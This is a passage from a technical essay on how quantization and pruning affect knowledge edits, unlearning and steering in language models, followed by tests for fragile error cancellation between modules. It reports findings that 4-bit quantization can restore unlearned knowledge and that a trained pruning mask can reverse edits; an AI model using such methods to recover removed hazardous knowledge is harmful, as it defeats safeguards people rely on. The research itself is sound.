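| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
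| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning and LoRA edits did much better when made after pruning than before it, but with GPTQ they did much better when made before compression. The order had almost no effect on general accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores for the two orders never differed by more than 0.02 for any pair of methods in the table.

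The pruning result probably arises because pruning an edited model causes damage after the editing method has finished. When the model is pruned first, the method can find a weight change that works despite the damage. Such an edit partly compensates for the compression, but it may fit the questions it was trained on better than others. Fine-tuning edits made after Wanda pruning scored 0.94 on the edited questions but 0.69 on rephrased ones, compared with 0.99 and 0.82 in the uncompressed model.

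The results for MEMIT are less dependable. Its edits scored 0.94 after 8-bit GPTQ, five points higher than without compression, although 8-bit rounding hardly changes a model. When Wanda pruned the weights after a MEMIT edit, the score was 0.70 at 25 percent pruning but 0.85 at 35 percent. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report that the order of editing and pruning has a large effect for MEMIT and Wanda, but this finding depends on the 25 percent setting. At that setting, the effect was small in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B and close to zero in Mistral and Yi models.

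### Did rounding erase the edit?

The simplest explanation for a failed edit in a quantized model is that the weight changes were too small to survive rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose this explanation for unlearning in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, where they tested methods that suppress particular knowledge while protecting a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

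Zhang and colleagues argue that these unlearning methods change the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values when quantized. In their example, the largest weight is 200, so neighbouring quantized values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Another experiment supports this explanation. When they made larger changes to selected modules during unlearning, 4-bit quantization brought back much less of the unlearned knowledge, though some of the resulting models lost other abilities.

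A change smaller than the rounding step can survive rounding. Suppose the step is 25, unlearning raises each of 1,000 weights by 1, and the weights start at random positions between grid values. About 40 weights cross a rounding boundary and move by 25 each, so the total change is still about 1,000. If each weight rises by only 0.01, usually none crosses and the change disappears.

Compressing before editing loses more of the edit, because the weights then start exactly on the grid. Plain rounding to the same grid reverses every change smaller than half a step (12.5 in the example), however many weights share it. This could explain why fine-tuning and LoRA edits did so badly after GPTQ, and why the order of editing and compression made no difference to them at 8 bits.

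Kolbeinsson and colleagues found a similar pattern with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal vectors on the targeted subject. They measured accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and computer security, where guessing scores 0.25. The original model scored 0.58, and RMU alone reduced this to 0.29. The score was 0.27 when 4-bit GPTQ followed RMU but 0.45 when GPTQ came first. Quantizing after unlearning did not bring the knowledge back, whereas it did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The two studies used different unlearning methods and tests, and RMU may make changes large enough to survive quantization.

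AWQ fits the explanation less well. It also rounds to 4 bits, but edits made after AWQ survived the second compression almost completely. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding them, so a second pass could produce a different grid on which small changes are more likely to survive, but this is only a guess.

Lakra and Feng (2026), in *CACHE-UK*, also blame rounding for failed edits. When they edited financial facts in a 4-bit model with 3 billion parameters, four standard editing methods succeeded on nearly 100 percent of the original prompts but on only 12 to 22 percent of paraphrases. If rounding had erased the edits, they should have failed on the original prompts too. The paper reports a single run and no full-precision results for the same edits, so the poor results on paraphrases may have little to do with quantization. In the larger Llama model, MEMIT edits made after 4-bit AWQ scored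 0.89 on rephrased questions.

If rounding removes the edit's effect, the edited and unedited models should have almost the same weights after compression. Storing the edit separately at higher precision should then restore the effect.

### Did compression remove what the edit needs?

An edit can also fail because the layer no longer receives the input that triggers it. In the simplest form of a rank-one edit, which Lakra and Feng describe, the change to a weight matrix $W$ is

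$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

where $k$ is the layer's input vector for the fact and $v_{\text{new}}$ is the output that produces the new answer. For the input $k$, the edited matrix outputs exactly $v_{\text{new}}$. For another input $\hat{k}$, the edit adds only the fraction $k^\top\hat{k}/k^\top k$ of the intended change. If an upstream simplification removes features that account for a third of the squared length of $k$, the edit has two-thirds of its intended effect, even though the weights that store it are intact.

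Pruning can also remove those weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a pruning pattern to undo edits made with ROME, a method that changes one fact at a time. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10 percent of the edited layer's weights reversed 83 percent of the edits used in training, and in most cases the model's top prediction returned to the original model's. The pattern also worked on edits not used in training. The old fact was therefore still present, and the edit depended on relatively few weights. Ordinary pruning doesn't target those weights, and fine-tuning edits in Llama-3-8B still scored 0.96 after Wanda removed a quarter of the weights.

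Edits may be fragile under any later change, not only compression. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) trained edited models further on unrelated data. In the worst case, the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 93 to 50 percent. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that an edit is concentrated in the layer it changes, while facts learned in pretraining are spread over several layers. Comparing edited facts with ordinary facts that the model predicted equally well would show whether the edits are especially vulnerable to compression.

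If compression removed the relevant input features, the edited layer's output should change too little on the edited question. Giving that layer its original input should restore the change. If pruning instead removed the weights that store the edit, restoring those weights should restore the change. Neither remedy requires changing later layers.

### Did a downstream layer compensate wrongly?

In the Eiffel Tower example, the edited signal reaches the downstream module, but the module adds a correction that no longer fits. The sign of this failure is that the edited layer's output changes as it does in the original model, but the final answer does not. Restoring the original downstream module should then bring back the edit's effect.

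An effect that is too large would also be informative, because wrong compensation can strengthen an edit, whereas rounding or removing part of it will usually weaken it. In the two-feature example, an edit of size $D$ moved the output by $1.9D$. Edit success cannot reveal this, because it counts a correct answer as a success however much probability the model assigns it. Side effects on unrelated questions might show it, but the measure that Kolbeinsson and colleagues used for these is of little help, since even the unedited model scored only 0.04 out of 1. A random edit of the same size is a more useful control, because it shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the weights at all. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) includes this control in experiments on a small language model.

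Neither Kolbeinsson and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of a later layer compensating wrongly after an edit. They judged the finished models by their outputs and did not trace an edit from one layer to the next. Unlike QEP, the compression methods they used do not fit a layer to correct the error it inherits from earlier layers. But GPTQ and SparseGPT adjust the remaining weights within a matrix to offset the damage from compression, and those adjustments could conceivably interfere with an edit.

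The results suggest that such adjustments within a matrix were not the main cause of the failures. Wanda leaves the weights it keeps unchanged, while SparseGPT adjusts them. When models were edited before pruning, both methods gave almost the same scores for fine-tuning edits (0.65 and 0.64) and for LoRA edits (0.37 and 0.36). Zhang and colleagues likewise found that suppressed knowledge returned to a similar extent after plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ, although plain rounding fits nothing to calibration text. Later layers that learned to oppose earlier ones during training could still have responded wrongly.

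### Steering against the next layer

Steering edits a model's activations by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier research in which effective steering needed up to ten times a feature's highest observed strength. They conjecture that the steering had to overcome the next layer's correction, which in uncompressed models weakens beyond about twice a layer's normal contribution.

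For example, suppose the next layer removes half of what steering adds, but never more than 1 unit. Adding 1 unit leaves 0.5 and adding 10 leaves 9, so a tenfold increase in steering has eighteen times the effect.

The conjecture is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Patrawala and colleagues amplified a layer's whole contribution, whereas steering usually amplifies one feature, which may be a small part of that contribution. Doubling the contribution is therefore not comparable to making a feature ten times stronger. The next layer also reinforces some directions, so it should not counteract every feature. Patrawala and colleagues propose using the Jacobian to find directions that the next layer does not correct and steering along those, which would also test the conjecture.

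If they are right, compression could change how strongly steering works even when it leaves the steered feature intact. Suppose the next layer originally removes half of a 1-unit addition, and compression weakens it so that it removes only a quarter. The compressed model then keeps 0.75 units instead of 0.5, so a steering strength chosen on the original model would be too high.

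## Tests that separate robust computation from cancellation

The editing experiments evaluated finished models by their answers, which can't show which module caused a failure. To find out whether two modules cancel each other's errors, a researcher has to change one and leave the other unchanged. Several tests do this, and the resources they require vary widely.

### Swapping modules between the two models

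Suppose someone has simplified an upstream module and then fitted a downstream module to compensate. Each module now has an original and a changed version, which gives four possible networks. The swap test runs all four on the same text and measures how far each output is from the original's. Let $E_{\text{up}}$ be the mean squared error when only the upstream module has changed, $E_{\text{down}}$ the error when only the downstream module has changed, and $E_{\text{both}}$ the error when both have. The interaction term is

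$$I = E_{\text{both}} - E_{\text{up}} - E_{\text{down}}$$

and a negative value means that the two errors cancel. (Anyone who measures prediction loss instead of distance from the original must add the original model's own loss to the right-hand side.)

In the two-feature example, the simplified upstream module drops $x_2$, and the compensated downstream module multiplies $x_1$ by 1.9. The downstream module's weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, which affects the output only when the original upstream module supplies $x_2$.

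| Upstream | Downstream | Output | Error at correlation 0.9 | Error at 0 | Error at −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified | Original | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Compensated | $1.9x_1 + x_2$ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Simplified | Compensated | $1.9x_1$ | 0.19 | 1.81 | 3.43 |
| Interaction | | | −1.62 | 0 | +1.62 |

The error from each change alone does not depend on the correlation, so testing the modules separately would not reveal the problem. The upstream change adds $-x_2$ to the output and the downstream change adds $0.9x_1$. The interaction is twice the average product of these two errors, or $-1.8s$ at a correlation of $s$. An interaction that is strongly negative on familiar text but vanishes or turns positive under a shift is the warning sign of fragile cancellation. Dividing the interaction by $E_{\text{up}} + E_{\text{down}}$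 allows comparison between modules whose errors differ in scale. Complete cancellation then gives −1, and the three columns give −0.90, 0 and +0.90.

If the interaction stays strongly negative on every kind of text, the compensation probably doesn't depend on the text. The network can still be unsafe to repair, because restoring only the upstream module leaves the error $E_{\text{down}}$. In Guo's coarse-grid example without compensation, the rounding errors offset each other for every input, because the network multiplies its input by three numbers. But restoring the first weight alone raises the error from 0.016 to 0.784.

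If the error grows on new text while the interaction stays near zero, that suggests the model has lost information. Suppose $x_2$ has a variance of 0.01 on familiar data and 1 on new data. Dropping it without compensation gives an error of 0.01 on familiar data and 1 on new data, but the interaction is zero on both. The swap test can therefore distinguish the two explanations that Friedman and colleagues left open when they compared outputs, at least when both modules have been changed.

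The test can't detect compensation by an unchanged downstream module. If such a module offsets part of an upstream error, $E_{\text{up}}$ already includes that reduction, and $E_{\text{down}}$ and the interaction are both zero.

*Weight Patching* (2026) provides a precedent for exchanging parts of a computation between related models. It copies activations from a specialised model into a base model while both read the same input. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study a quantity with the same four-part form as the swap test's interaction. They work with activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt. Their interaction compares outputs rather than errors, and it is zero if everything after the component is affine (a linear function plus a constant). The outputs in the table also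 combine to zero:

$$1.9x_1 - x_1 - (1.9x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 0$$

The two changes simply add, so an interaction computed on outputs would miss the cancellation. The swap test has to use errors.

Running only some of the four networks can be misleading. Simplifying the upstream module raises the error by 1 if the downstream module is the original, but lowers it by 0.62 if it is the compensated one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in real models. They ranked attention heads both by putting an altered activation into a normal run and by putting a normal activation into an altered run. For GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt only exchanged the names. The correlation fell to 0.51 when the prompt was changed more, and to 0.15 for GPT-2 Medium with such prompts.

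Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran an experiment close to a swap test. They replaced all four MLPs of a small language model with transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output. They trained one set of transcoders on clean activations from the original model and another on activations that carried the errors of earlier transcoders. They then tested each set on both kinds of input.

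| Training input | Rise in loss on clean input | Rise in loss on input with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| With errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The second row is the most informative because removing the inherited errors made these transcoders much worse, whereas a transcoder that imitates its MLP faithfully should do at least as well on clean input. They had evidently learned to rely on those errors, and Bushnaq and colleagues call this "a compensatory strategy". Transcoders trained one layer at a time, which could not adjust to each other, raised the loss by only 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

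Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the transcoders with only one MLP replaced at a time, but they averaged those results over the layers, so the experiment does not give an interaction term for any particular pair of modules. The experiment shows that the transcoders depended on each other's errors, but because it used only ordinary text from the same collection, it does not show how they would behave after a distribution shift.

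### Following the error through the layers

The swap test requires two changed modules. To test for compensation that training produced, a researcher can instead record the residual stream of the original and simplified models after every layer. The researcher can then compute the length of the error $\Delta h^{(\ell)}$ relative to the length of the stream, and the inner product between the error entering a layer and the error that layer adds.

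If the error is small at every layer, later layers have little to cancel. If it is large in the middle layers but the output is still accurate, later layers may have removed or offset the error, or it may lie in directions that no later module uses. A negative inner product shows that a layer reduced the error it received. But the inner product can miss cancellation between two later modules that respond to the same error in opposite ways, because their responses cancel in the output while the error stays in the residual stream.

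Researchers can distinguish cancellation from a harmless error by giving the altered vector to one downstream module at a time while the others receive the original. In the earlier autoencoder example, dropping the unused coordinate and taking the detour both left the output unchanged, but the absolute changes in the two units' contributions add up to 0 for the dropped coordinate and 2 for the detour. Comparing this total with the net change in the output shows how much cancelled. The comparison is exact when the modules' contributions add, and approximate when one module feeds another.

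Averages over many tokens can hide rare failures, such as the positions where Chen and colleagues saw the error grow out of control, so it helps to examine the largest errors separately. It also helps to repeat the measurement on text from a different distribution. An error that is large on both kinds of text but is opposed only on the familiar kind is much stronger evidence of fragile cancellation than just finding a larger error on the new text.

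Two models can have matching activations but compute them differently. Olah's memorising transcoder reproduced the repeated input exactly, and the cross-layer transcoder for the Boolean function matched the outputs of both layers while skipping an intermediate step. The loss that Braun and colleagues added on later activations can't rule out such differences either. Detecting them requires testing the models on new combinations of inputs or after an edit.

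### Refitting the correction on new samples

A correction fitted to calibration data may reflect accidents of one sample. One way to check is to refit it on several fresh samples of the same size and test every version on text that none of them used. Each test should include the simplified model without any correction, so that it measures how much the correction reduces error on the same input.

If the correction helps on the sample it was fitted on but not on other text from the same source, it has overfitted, and a larger sample or a lower correction strength may fix this. If some refits help and others don't, the method is too unstable to judge by a single fit. Text used to choose between corrections is no longer held out, as Guo's network rule showed, so the final score needs a third set of text.

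Agreement between refits is weak evidence of robustness to a shift, though. In the two-feature example, the fitted coefficient for the missing feature is 0.9. With 100 independent samples, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.19/100}$, or about 0.04, so nearly all refits would give a value between 0.81 and 0.99. They would do well on held-out data from the same source, but all of them would increase the error if the correlation fell to zero. More calibration data of the same kind would make the refits agree more closely without fixing this problem.

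The test therefore also needs inputs that break the correlation. In the earlier contract example, with an upstream error of $0.5b$ for legal text and a correction of $-0.5c$ for numbered clauses, four kinds of text separate the two features:

| Text | $b$ | $c$ | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered contract | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contract without numbers | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
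| Numbered recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Recipe without numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction helps only when both features are present, and it makes the model err on the numbered recipe, where the uncorrected model doesn't. A correction that responded to the upstream error itself would help with both kinds of contract and leave both recipes unchanged. Testing only contracts and plain recipes would not reveal this difference.

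Researchers can break a correlation only if they already suspect it. To look for unknown ones, they can rank a large collection of held-out passages by how much the correction increased the error, then read the worst. If those passages share a feature, the researchers can write or collect new passages with and without it. The new passages are necessary because some of the worst few out of thousands will be there by chance.

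### Giving both models the same edit

An edit can separate features that never occur apart in ordinary text. Apply the same edit to the original and simplified models, and subtract each model's unedited output from its edited one. Call the resulting changes $r$ and $\hat{r}$. Two numbers compare them:

$$\text{size} = \frac{\langle \hat{r}, r \rangle}{\|r\|^2}, \qquad \text{direction} = \frac{\langle \hat{r}, r \rangle}{\|\hat{r}\|\,\|r\|}$$

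Size and direction both equal 1 when the models respond identically. If the original model's output changes by $(1, 0)$ and the simplified model's by $(0.6, 0.6)$, the size is 0.6 and the direction is 0.71. The simplified model makes only 60% of the original's change and adds an unwanted change of 0.6 in the second coordinate.

Subtracting the unedited outputs is essential because a compressed model may start with a small error that happens to move its edited answer closer to the original's, making a wrong response to the edit look right. For the same reason, the comparison should use logits or internal vectors rather than the rate at which edits succeed.

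Repeating the edit in all four networks from the swap test shows where a wrong response comes from. The table gives the change in output when an edit adds $D$ to one or both features before the upstream module.

| Edit | Original network | Only upstream simplified | Only downstream compensated | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ rises by $D$ | $D$ | $D$ | $1.9D$ | $1.9D$ |
| $x_2$ rises by $D$ | $D$ | 0 | $D$ | 0 |
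| Both rise by $D$ | $2D$ | $D$ | $2.9D$ | $1.9D$ |

The excessive response to $x_1$ appears whenever the downstream module is the compensated one, so wrong compensation causes it. Lost information explains the missing response to $x_2$, which appears whenever the upstream module is the simplified one. The two faults nearly cancel when both features increase together, so an edit that preserves the features' usual correlation is a poor way to detect either fault.

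Adding a direction to the activations is simpler than changing weights, since rounding can't erase the added direction. A test of a weight edit should give the original and compressed models the same weight change, kept at full precision. Running an editing method separately on each model lets the method adapt its change to the compressed model's faults, so the result shows whether the compressed model can be edited, but not whether it responds as the original does.

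Every deliberate edit needs a random edit of the same size as a control. If the two models also respond differently to random edits, the compressed model may simply be more sensitive to disturbance in general. Even with this control, the test covers only the edit directions and sizes tried.

### Changing a signal in steps

The swap test compares no upstream simplification with all of it. Intermediate steps show what amount of error the downstream module is adjusted to. Let $h$ be the original upstream output and $\Delta h$ the error from simplification. Pass on $h + t\,\Delta h$ and raise the dose $t$ from 0 to 1. In the two-feature example, the error with the original downstream module is $t^2$ for any correlation $s$. With the compensated module it is

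$$0.81 + t^2 - 1.8\,s\,t$$

| Dose $t$ | Original downstream | Compensated, correlation 0.9 | Compensated, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.81 |

With the original module, less simplification always means less error. With the compensated module on familiar data, the error is smallest at a dose of $0.9s = 0.81$ and more than four times as large at zero. A minimum well away from zero is a sign that the module depends on the upstream error. If an engineer later raises the precision of a layer upstream of such a module, a partial improvement may help while a complete one does harm.

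Varying the dose can also distinguish the two downstream modules that looked the same on contracts. Suppose a numbered contract produces an upstream error of $0.5t$ at dose $t$. The module that responds to numbered clauses subtracts 0.5 at every dose, while the module that removes half of the error it receives subtracts $0.25t$. Both oppose the error at full dose, but only the second module's correction changes with the error.

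Comparing a single ablation with the normal model gives only two doses, which can show whether a module responds but not whether the response is gradual, switches on at a threshold or levels off. When Ahmad and colleagues checked their fitted lines at further doses, the predictions were typically off by 9 percent of the range of a unit's responses. If compression had weakened a module's compensating response, running the same procedure on the original and compressed models would show a flatter slope in the compressed one.

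Varying one upstream unit at a time can underestimate how strongly the rest of the network compensates. In the models where two neurons carried the core signal, Ahmad and colleagues weakened each neuron alone and then both together. Slightly weakening both moved the downstream units more than the two separate effects combined. They attribute this to the signal that the untouched neuron still carried when only one was weakened.

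The doses should stay within the range that ordinary inputs produce, the only range in which Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear response. Reporting how much the response at each dose varies between prompts would also be useful.

### Random and adversarial masks

All these tests become impractical when many modules may depend on each other. With 24 modules, each either changed or unchanged, there are about 17 million combinations. Parameter decomposition, a method from interpretability research, deals with this by sampling combinations.

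Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix of a network into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. The aim is for only a few subcomponents to matter for any given input. A second, much smaller set of networks, the causal-importance function, predicts a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent $c$ and input $x$. A value of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay intact, and 0 means removing any part of it should make no difference.

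Training tests these predictions directly. It multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the importance is 1, the mask is always 1. If the importance is 0.4, the mask lies anywhere between 0.4 and 1. The masked network has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes every importance towards zero. The function can therefore afford a high value only for subcomponents that the network really needs on that input.

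Independent masks penalise subcomponents that work only together. Suppose subcomponent A adds $a$ to the output and subcomponent B adds $-a$. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once would accept both as unimportant. The table shows what happens with independent masks.

| Importance of A and B | Error when both are removed | Mean squared error with random masks | Worst squared error |
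|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | $a^2/6$ | $a^2$ |
| 1 and 0 | Mask keeps A | $a^2/3$ | $a^2$ |
| 1 and 1 | Masks keep both | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is accurate under every mask, so training favors marking both as important if the drop in error outweighs the penalty on importance. Marking just one is worse than marking neither.

Disrupting more of a model can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small with their values on a different prompt. This reduced the correct name's lead by less than replacing only the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task. Replacing the other heads' outputs evidently offset part of the damage from replacing the circuit's.

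In tests on toy models, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's method recovered the known mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues then applied an extended version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The extension adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging masks but can change only what the causal-importance function rates as unimportant. Without the adversary, training produced decompositions for which an adversary could make the output worse than random.

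The test needs an adversary because random masks rarely make the errors all add in the same direction. Suppose a network contains 100 cancelling pairs like A and B, all affecting the same output. Under random masks, the errors partly average out, and the mean squared error is about $17a^2$. An adversary that keeps every positive member and removes every negative one raises the squared error to $10{,}000a^2$.

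The resulting decomposition uses about 205 of its roughly 10,000 active subcomponents for an average token. Its accuracy depends on the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues express this accuracy partly as recovered pretraining compute, which is how far through training the original model was when its loss matched the decomposition's.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
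| None: all subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The losses look larger as percentages than in perplexity because models improve slowly late in training. Random masks raise perplexity from about 15.0 to 17.1. The decomposition is much less robust to the adversary, with some robustness to a short search but none to a long one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8.

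Bushnaq and colleagues also warn against training a decomposition on the measure used to test it. They could reproduce the original output almost perfectly with only the important subcomponents by adding that condition to the training loss. This result would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the original computation, because training could have fitted those subcomponents to each other's errors.

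The same idea can be adapted to a compressed model, where nobody has to train a decomposition. Restore a random half of the modules to their original weights, measure the output error and repeat with other random halves. If the errors from different modules simply add, and each module has an independent 50 percent chance of staying compressed, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(S + T)$$

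where $S$ is the squared error of the fully compressed model and $T$ is the sum of the squared errors from compressing each module alone. Without cancellation, $S = T$ and restoring half of the modules halves the error. If cancellation makes $S$ less than a third of $T$, restoring half of them increases the error. In the two-feature example, $S$ is 0.19 and $T$ is 1.81, so the average is 0.5, which is also the average of the four networks in the swap test.

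This version of the test shows whether cancellation exists somewhere in the network without requiring a prior guess about which modules take part, but it doesn't identify those modules. It also has to be run on shifted text to show whether the cancellation is fragile. Another limitation is that real errors don't add exactly.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

A strong intervention can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and the model's failure there may not be evidence of how it normally works. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 to a method that swaps activations along one direction. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) analyses Makelov and colleagues' toy example.

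The network has three hidden units and copies its input $x$ to its output. The first and third units both equal $x$, and the second is always zero. The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the signal normally travels through the third unit. For an input of 1, the hidden state is $(1, 0, 1)$. If we replace this state's component along the direction that mixes the first two units equally with the component from an input of 5, the state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The intervention succeeds completely, but it works through the second unit, which no natural input activates.

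Makelov and colleagues detect such cases by splitting a direction into a part that the next matrix ignores and a part that affects its output. They treat the result as an illusion if exchanging only the second part has a much weaker effect than exchanging the whole direction. Wu and colleagues object that this rule can reject correct explanations. Exchanging the third unit, which really carries the signal, also gives an output of 5, but exchanging only the part that affects the next matrix's output gives 1.8.

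The figure of 1.8 assumes the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1, and that this would make the apparent illusion even larger. In this example, rescaling removes the illusion because the exchange then gives an output of 5. But it does the same for the misleading direction, since the output depends on only one combination of the units. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect and the correct one only 20 percent. The rule fails to identify the correct direction here with or without rescaling, so the objection holds even though the reasoning about rescaling is wrong.

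The dispute also concerns real models. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-2's MLP layers that represent the order of names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. According to Wu and colleagues, exchanging activations along these directions gave the intended answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also reject the word "illusion", arguing that a dormant path activated by an intervention is still a fact about the network.

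Requiring natural states would be too strict for tests of cancellation. Even exchanging the correct unit produces the state $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input can produce because the first and third units are equal on every input. Tests with edits have to create unusual combinations, because a fragile correction works on the usual ones. A more useful precaution is to check that each signal a downstream module receives is within its normal range. If an edit moves $x_1$ to another value in its normal range and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, only the combination is new. If an edit activates a unit that is otherwise always zero, the result shows how the network responds to that edit but gives little evidence about ordinary text.

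Complete robustness to adversarial masks is also a questionable standard. Bushnaq and colleagues describe networks that contain many circuits, only a few of which are in use on any input. The others each add a little noise. If 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is usually around 0.3 in magnitude, which the network can tolerate. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises it to about 5. Most people would still call these circuits unimportant for that input.

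But if the requirement is too weak, useless explanations can pass. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every training input, each built to give the right output on that input alone. This is just a lookup table, but it passes perfectly if the test keeps only the component marked as important. It would fail if the test also kept a few of the other components, since they interfere with the answer. Researchers can also combine explanations from a decomposition that passes this stricter test, because the parts needed for one input and the parts needed for another should work together on both.

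As a compromise, their evaluation gives the adversary one set of masks for 128 passages at once. This makes it harder to exploit noise on a single input and easier to find systematic faults. The decomposition still failed after 160 steps. The result doesn't show how much of the failure comes from systematic faults, but Bushnaq and colleagues think considerably more robustness is achievable.

They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which parts someone might realistically remove and on which inputs the result has to work. For example, someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts that matter for biology, and that choice is very unlikely to match the noise on unrelated text. By the same reasoning, a compressed model has to withstand new text, and if an engineer will later repair or replace some of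 its layers, it also has to withstand those particular changes.

### Which tests to run first

The costs differ mainly in how many times a researcher has to run a model on each test text.

| Test | Runs for each text |
|---|---|
| Activations at every layer | 2: the original and the simplified model |
| Module swap | 2 more for each pair of modules |
| Refitted corrections | 1 for each refit, plus the cost of fitting |
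| Graded doses | 6 more for three intermediate doses with both downstream versions |
| Same edit in all four networks | 4 for each edit and 4 for its random control |
| Random restoration of modules | 1 for each set of modules |
| Adversarial masks | 1 forward and 1 backward run for each step of the search |

Comparing activations on both familiar and shifted text is a good first test because the two models already exist. The layers where the error shrinks most are good candidates for the module swap. If somebody fitted a correction, the refits and the inputs that break correlations come next, since they test the most likely way for it to fail. Graded doses show how far an engineer can safely restore the upstream module when the interaction between a pair of modules is strongly negative, but they are unlikely to add much when it is near zero on all texts.

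Edits take human effort beyond the runs themselves, because someone has to choose meaningful ones and check that they stay within a normal range. They are worth the effort if anyone intends to edit or steer the model. Random restoration is useful when tests that need less compute suggest cancellation but no pair of modules accounts for it. Testing fifty random sets takes fifty runs for each text and no gradients.

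An adversarial search should come last because it takes a lot of compute and its result is hard to interpret without knowing how the model behaves under random changes of the same kind. Training a full parameter decomposition takes even more compute, by a wide margin. Bushnaq and colleagues needed 400,000 training steps for a model about a hundredth the size of those in most compression studies.
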